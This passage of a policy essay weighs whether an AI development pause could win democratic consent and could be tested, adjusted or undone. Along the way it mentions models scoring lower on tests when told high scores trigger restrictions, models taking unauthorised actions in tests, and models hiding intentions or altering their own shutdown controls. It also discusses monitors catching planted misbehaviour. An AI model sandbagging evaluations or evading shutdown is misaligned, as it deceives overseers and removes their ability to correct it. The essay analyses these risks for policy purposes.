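A short pause might stay popular because most people wouldn't notice what they were missing. A patient, for example, can't know that a delayed medicine would have worked. Voters would much more easily notice a fall in share prices, or a Chinese system that was clearly better than anything Americans could buy, and they might blame the pause for the fall even if it had other causes. Current polls give very little evidence of how voters would react to either, and even less of whether they would accept a pause lasting decades.

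### The November votes on data centers

On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on local measures about data centers, but not on AI itself. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 measures in 10 states. Mahoney's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. The side that wanted restrictions therefore won about 40 votes, though counts differ slightly. Mahoney counts nearly 40 measures in total, and Ruddock counts 13 states.

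Only some of these votes imposed a ban. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) lists bans, limits on power use, zoning disputes, agreements with developers and advisory questions. In some places, voters imposed the restriction by rejecting a project. Ten Ohio cities and villages changed their charters to restrict the largest data centers, several of them with at least 70% of the vote. Mahoney reports that 77% of voters across all the measures rejected data center development, and that citizens had started more than half of the measures.

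These votes show democratic approval much more strongly than a poll would, because voters were willing to give up possible tax revenue and construction jobs. But they were deciding what companies could build nearby. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, names energy bills, land use and the economic effects of AI development as voters' concerns. Mahoney adds water and air pollution, and quotes an organiser in northern Florida who heard about utility bills on almost every doorstep. People with these worries might be satisfied if the company built its data center in another county and trained the same model there.

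A 2026 survey is good evidence that opposition to data centers and fear of AI are separate. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* reports that 61% of adults opposed new data centers in their area in the summer of 2026, up from 49% in February and March. Their broader views of AI stayed stable over the same months. Of the 1,320 people in the summer survey, 1,241 had also taken part in the earlier one (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026), so the change can't be explained by pollsters reaching different people.

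Some voters surely did have AI's dangers in mind. William Lawrence, a Democratic candidate for Congress in Michigan, campaigned for a pause on both AI models and data center construction, and argued that even a 5% chance of certain disasters was too much. But ballots don't record voters' reasons, and counting all these votes as consent to an AI pause would include people who only wanted cheaper electricity.

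### People who would have no vote

A seat belt law mostly binds people who can vote for the legislature that passed it. A worldwide AI pause would affect more than eight billion people, about 4% of them American. The Sanders and Casar bill seeks agreements meant to apply everywhere, but Americans cannot consent on behalf of people in India or Nigeria by voting or answering polls.

The usual substitute for individual consent is a treaty, in which each government agrees on behalf of its citizens. This works reasonably well where voters can replace the government. China has no competitive national elections, so its government could join a pause without its people having any say. But a pause without China would be much less effective, so the most useful agreement would bind a great many people who hadn't approved it.

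Other treaties also lack the consent of some of the people they bind. Governments without free elections have signed agreements against nuclear and chemical weapons, and few people think that makes the agreements illegitimate. Those treaties mainly restrict governments and weapons makers. An AI pause would similarly restrict a small number of developers. Everyone else would lose the chance of a better product rather than a freedom they now have, so the lack of a vote is less serious for them.

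But the comparison is imperfect, because ordinary people gain little from nerve gas, while advanced AI might cure their diseases. Someone with an untreatable illness in a poor country could lose a great deal from a decision made in Washington and Beijing. Pressure also makes a government's agreement less voluntary. Under an export ban like the one in the data center bill, a small country might agree mainly to keep buying chips.

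Respondents to Bryson Gillette's survey preferred international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations over the companies building advanced AI to decide whether and how to develop it. Scientists could help governments judge the risk, but they aren't elected, and they would have no more authority than anyone else to decide how much risk people in another country should accept.

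### Nobody voted for the risk either

Supporters of a pause can reply that the companies never asked for consent to build advanced AI. Jacob Coxon, the former Anthropic researcher, accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who helps lead Anthropic's safety research, considers the risk from present models low but puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. If that estimate is roughly right, a few companies are exposing billions of people to a danger that those people have not accepted and can't avoid.

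This is a good answer to anyone who objects to a pause only because it would bind some people against their will. Continuing to develop AI also affects people against their will, and affects more of them if the technology fails. But, as with Bostrom's surgery, the same argument can be used against a pause on behalf of sick people who would rather take the risk. If every policy needed each person's consent, governments couldn't allow advanced AI or stop it.

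Still, most people think that a claim not to be killed is stronger than a claim to receive a medicine that nobody has invented yet. Free societies also let companies launch products such as phones without a vote, but only if the products don't put other people in serious danger. A machine with a 10% chance of killing everyone would need far more than a referendum. If the risk were one in a billion, hardly anyone would expect the companies to ask. The reply therefore depends on the danger being real, and the lack of a vote doesn't show that it is.

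Even if the danger is real, a lack of consent is first of all a reason to hold a vote, and the vote might not produce a pause. The result could depend on how officials frame the question. If developers needed public approval before building superhuman AI, as the 2025 letter demands, voters would probably refuse, since only 16% of Bryson Gillette's respondents wanted developers to go ahead under normal business conditions or faster. But if supporters of a ban on more powerful systems needed public approval, and voters could choose safety standards instead, voters might reject the ban, which lost by three to one in the AI Policy Institute's poll.

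The argument does support a pause in one situation. If developers were about to take an irreversible step, letting them continue while the public deliberated would decide the matter before anyone had voted. A government would then have a good reason to stop that step until the public could decide fairly. This would justify a pause of months, or perhaps a year or two, but a longer one would need the voters' approval or some other justification.

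No existing body could hold a vote on an AI pause for the whole world. Congress could hold one for the United States, and its members would have to defend the result to the people it bound. They might well vote instead for the standards that most Americans seem to prefer and let AI companies keep building.

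## Could an AI restriction be tested, adjusted and undone?

Britain tried out its seat belt law for three years, so MPs who disliked compulsion could judge the law by its results before voting to keep it. Americans who hesitate over an AI pause might accept one on similar terms. But an AI pause may lack two advantages of the seat belt trial. Britain had enough crashes every month to show a difference, and it could have gone back to the old rules without lasting harm.

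### What could one state find out?

Researchers could compare American states' seat belt laws because millions of people drive in each state, and a crash in Ohio doesn't change the death toll in Oregon. AI laws mostly bind companies, and only a few companies build the most capable models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, incident reporting and safety frameworks, which are developers' written plans for managing serious dangers. If a company publishes its safety plan because California requires it, people everywhere can read it, so Texas can't serve as a comparison group. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Ziosi and co-authors expect California's implementation of its law to affect AI policy across the United States and abroad. That influence would be useful if the law is good, but it would make the law's effect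 harder to measure.

On 7 December 2026, California lawmakers introduced a package of bills that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes a bill that would limit how much of their computing power the five fastest-moving labs could devote to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that can then do the same. The labs would have to produce monthly safety reports for independent checking, and the state's emergency services office would adjust the limits every quarter.

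If the bill passed, officials would soon learn whether they could distinguish computing power spent on self-improvement from that spent on ordinary programming. They would also learn whether the labs reported honestly, how much the limits cost them, and whether they moved work out of the state. Congress would want to know this before passing a national version.

The trial could not show whether the limits had made a global catastrophe less likely. If the yearly chance of one were, say, 1% and the limits halved it, the chance of five years without a catastrophe would be 97.5% with the limits and 95.1% without them. Five years without one would therefore be almost no evidence that the limits worked. Comparing California with its neighbors would not help either, because a catastrophe that began in Nevada would reach California too.

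A local pause may also protect nobody if development continues elsewhere. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by one state would probably gain less, since labs elsewhere in the country could carry on.

Officials could still measure smaller, frequent failures, such as models taking unauthorised actions during tests. They might introduce a safeguard at one lab before the others and compare the results. With five labs the comparison would be weak, and they would learn more by running the same model with and without the safeguard. Even then, they would have to assume that a safeguard that prevents small failures also makes a catastrophe less likely.

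Congress could also stop states from experimenting. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a plan from June that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. Opinion in Congress seems to have shifted since then. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that none of the three main federal AI bills under consideration in early December would override stronger state laws.

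### Seven rungs for AI

A ladder like the Nuffield Council's also works for AI restrictions, although these mostly remove choices from developers. The table gives an actual law or proposal for each rung, from mildest to most restrictive. Its ratings are rough. The last column covers loss of control because that danger is the usual reason for wanting a pause.

| Rung | Law or proposal | Burden | Can officials test it? | Can they undo it? | Could it prevent loss of control? |
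|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | State laws in California, New York and Illinois | Slight | Yes, by checking reports against events | Easily | Only by giving a warning that others act on |
| Outside testing | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 version | Modest | Yes, by planting faults for testers to find | Easily | Only if tests reveal what models hide |
| Approval before release | MONITOR Act | Moderate, from delayed products | Partly, by studying the models they block | Easily | Not if the failure happens inside a lab |
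| Limits on capability growth | SAFE AI Act draft | Heavy if the limits are tight | Partly, if they can measure growth | Yes, by raising the limits | Possibly, but only in American labs |
| Conditional pause | Human Control Over AI Act | Heavy for the research it stops | The enforcement, but not the benefit | Yes, if developers can meet the conditions | Possibly, if rivals stop too |
| Global halt | Draft international agreement | Very heavy | The enforcement, but not the benefit | With difficulty | Yes, if nearly everyone complies |
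| Permanent ban | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Very heavy, and growing over time | The enforcement, but not the benefit | Only by repeal | Yes, if other countries also ban it |

The original FRONTIER Act would have required independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A revised version would also let the government block dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards.

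Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Such a rule suits dangers that begin when the public can use a product. But loss of control could begin earlier, and the break-ins of 2026 happened during tests, before any customer was involved.

The draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally. It would also let a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, require companies to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on development inputs such as computing power. Hashim and colleagues think the center could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research. Officials could loosen or tighten such limits as they learned more, which makes them the easiest of the heavier measures to adjust. But most of the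 act would take 18 months to come into effect, and developers could release several new generations of models in that time.

Emergency orders are hard to place on the ladder because they are severe, but each affects one model and officials could lift it the next day. The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary power to halt dangerous models almost immediately, and Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a separate plan to let the Department of Homeland Security order a model's shutdown. Such an order works only while the company controls every copy of the model, because nobody can recall the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) once strangers have downloaded them.

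### Pausing only when something happens

A conditional pause can depend on what developers are doing or on what their models can do. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has planned a bill for the first kind of pause, the Human Control Over AI Act. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, reports that it would ban models that recursively improve themselves, or that change their own core objectives or shutdown controls without human involvement. The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and a new agency approved the activity. Other development could continue under license.

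A pause that depends on what models can do would start only when tests found a dangerous ability. For example, a developer might have to stop once its model could complete 80% of the steps needed to copy itself onto new computers, with an 80% success rate. Development would resume when the developer showed that it had dealt with the danger. Nobody would have to give up anything they were already doing, and safety researchers could study stronger models than an immediate pause would allow. More people might also support it, since it is hard to argue for continuing to develop a model that has just failed a safety test.

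A restriction triggered by a test score depends entirely on the test, which is a weakness because some models score lower when told that a high score would lead to restrictions. Regulators could allow for this by setting the trigger well below the dangerous level. But the larger the safety margin, the sooner development stops and the closer the restriction comes to an immediate pause.

### A limit that has to keep moving

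The draft international agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 lets governments change its limits on computing power. Governments would need to lower the limits often, because better algorithms let developers train equally capable models with less computing power. Matthew Barnett cites an estimate, from research on image recognition, that the amount needed halves about every nine months. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^24, the agreement's limit, in about five years. To keep the most capable model allowed at the same level, governments would have to lower the limit by about 60% a year.

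The agreement's alternative is to also slow progress in algorithms by restricting some research. This part would be harder to enforce because inspectors can count chips, but they would have to rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers to find forbidden research.

Treaties are usually slow to change because so many governments have to agree. The draft puts an Executive Council in charge, with the United States and China as its first members, and is designed so that only a few countries have to agree to a change. This would make the halt easier to adjust or end, but most of the countries bound by it would have little say in those decisions.

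The plan also allows governments to build up to the full agreement in stages, so they could test chip inspections before stopping anything. But Scher and colleagues warn that monitoring becomes harder as chips spread and algorithms improve. If governments spent ten years on trials, they might no longer be able to enforce a halt, even with an excellent inspection system.

### How a temporary pause could become permanent

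In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance that legal restrictions would delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years, with no predictable end date. Governments could ban it openly, keep extending a short pause, or regulate it so strictly that nobody could build it. American nuclear power is an example of the last, because building new plants is legal but capacity has hardly grown since 1990.

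The example of an extended pause is also nuclear. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy, which became part of a plan to close all its nuclear plants. Barnett expects an AI pause to follow the same course for several reasons:

- Nobody knows how to prove that an AI system is safe, especially one that might hide its intentions. If the law demanded proof, developers might be unable to supply it for decades.
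- The longer governments waited, the more they would fear a sudden leap in capability from the overhang of computing power.
- People who wanted a permanent ban for other reasons, such as protecting jobs, would campaign to keep the pause.

Germany's nuclear moratorium didn't last through inertia alone, so it is a weaker example than it looks. Germany had planned to give up nuclear power years before Fukushima, and within months of the accident its parliament voted to replace the moratorium with a new, permanent phase-out. The case still shows that people who agree to a three-month halt can't count on getting the old policy back.

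Other moratoriums did end. In 1974 scientists stopped some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and they resumed them the following year after agreeing on safety precautions. In 2014 the US government paused funding for some research that makes viruses more dangerous, and it lifted the pause three years later when it introduced a new review procedure. Each moratorium covered a narrow field and ended after scientists or officials had worked out rules to replace it. Bans on human cloning have lasted, but few people want to clone anyone, whereas companies and governments would press hard to resume AI development.

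Barnett also doubts that a long pause could hold. A country that broke it might become enormously rich, and cheating would get easier as computing got cheaper. If a ban made chips 11 times as expensive, but the price of computing kept halving every two or three years, the price would return to its original level within about a decade. Barnett concludes that a pause lasting more than a few decades might need a global police state. Governments could instead try to stop chips from improving, which would be easier than watching everyone who owns a computer.

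Barnett's two worries are in tension, since a pause that nobody can enforce is unlikely to last forever. Both could come true only if governments answered each violation with more surveillance. The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 collapsed in 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing and the United States soon followed. The two countries signed a treaty against tests above ground two years later. An AI pause might collapse in the same way, leaving its supporters with an overhang of computing power and no agreement.

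Supporters of a pause can argue strongly that a legislature can repeal a mistaken pause, but there may be no way to recall a dangerous system after its release. This gives governments a reason to prefer delay when the evidence is evenly balanced.

Delay can also have irreversible effects. Patients can die waiting for a treatment, and a surveillance system built for the pause could outlast it. Barnett points out that East and West Germans still vote differently decades after reunification. The reply also applies only to some releases, since a company can withdraw most ordinary products if they cause trouble. It is most convincing for irreversible steps, such as publishing the weights of a model that could do catastrophic damage, or letting a system build its own successors without supervision.

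### Ways to keep a pause temporary

An expiry date is the simplest safeguard, and it matters most when a legislature is deadlocked, because the pause ends unless a majority votes to renew it. Under the data center bill, by contrast, Congress would have to vote to end the moratorium. Under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the end of the pause depends on the staffing and rules of a new department. A president who opposed AI could therefore prolong the pause by leaving jobs unfilled, while one who favored AI could fill them quickly and approve weak rules.

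Congress could reduce the risk of both mistakes by combining the approaches. For example, the pause could continue for the first two years unless Congress voted to end it, and after that lapse unless Congress voted to renew it. But developers who know the expiry date can have their chips ready for a leap when the pause ends. Regulators could respond by raising the computing limit in steps and testing the new models after each step.

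Published criteria would stop either side from changing its demands later, but developers have to be able to meet them. A law requiring proof of safety fails for the reason Barnett gives. The 2025 letter's condition, broad scientific agreement, is more realistic, though the letter doesn't specify how many scientists have to agree. Legislators could require results that independent testers can check, such as a monitoring system catching a set share of deliberately planted misbehavior. If researchers found a new danger, legislators would need to update the criteria and should have to explain the change.

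Reviewers should be independent of both the companies and the agency running the pause, which might lose staff and money when the pause ended. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House group, the SI Force, has told leading developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. Outside audits would be better than companies checking themselves, but auditors have a reason to be lenient with a company that pays them. Government evaluators avoid that problem, though politicians may pressure them.

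Reviewers could find out whether researchers had used a pause well, though they could not count the catastrophes it had prevented. If nobody had better ways to detect deception or control a model after a year, a second year would be harder to justify, because the first would have done nothing to reduce the danger that would return when the pause ended. Supporters would argue that AI was still too dangerous to continue developing, and they might be right.

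Regular votes would make politicians defend the pause to the people living under it, and would partly answer the complaint that those people never agreed to it. Such votes would suit a national pause better than an international one, because China might not give up its AI projects in return for an American promise that could lapse every year.

### Must governments try milder rules first?

Disclosure laws and outside testing are far milder than a halt, but the principle of least infringement favors a milder measure only if it works, and supporters of a halt deny that any of these would. Scher and colleagues accept that bans are not usually the best way to handle dangerous technologies. But they reject licensing for superintelligence because nobody, including regulators, knows how to make advanced AI share human values, which leaves inspectors without a safety standard that anyone knows how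 to meet.

This argument is sound if its premise is right, but a licensing agency that doesn't know how to make a system safe can refuse to approve it until somebody does. Licensing would then work as a conditional pause on the most dangerous systems while allowing others. It would fail if the agency approved something dangerous by mistake or gave in to pressure, or if the danger arose before anyone applied for approval. These failures are plausible, but Congress can make them less likely by writing a stricter law.

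The principle also can't be applied until a government decides how much risk is acceptable. If the goal is the lowest possible risk, a milder rule almost never qualifies, and the principle no longer protects anyone's freedom. Scher and colleagues call a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable and note that governments take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. By that standard, the limit would be below 0.1%, which disclosure and outside testing are very unlikely to achieve. A global halt might not achieve it either, because some countries might cheat.

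Supporters of a halt should compare it with the best milder rule, as well as with doing nothing. Suppose the risk of extinction is 10%, and licensing would cut it to 6% without delaying anything, while a halt would cut it to 4%. The earlier break-even calculation, which assumed that AI would end all deaths if it didn't cause extinction, requires each year of delay to cut the risk by about 0.75 percentage points. The halt cuts the risk by six points compared with doing nothing, enough to justify about eight years of delay, but by only two points compared with licensing, enough to justify less than three. These numbers are invented, but comparing a halt only with doing nothing does give it credit for safety that a milder rule could have provided.

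If milder rules are tried first, they may take the place of stronger ones. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that a draft law Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers could forestall stronger regulation later. The 1965 law that required a warning label on cigarettes had this effect, because it also blocked stricter labels. A mild AI law is less likely to do so if it leaves states free to go further, as the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act intend. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs calls the bill "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Congress could also set a date for reviewing the law, so that legislators would have to decide whether the milder rules had worked.
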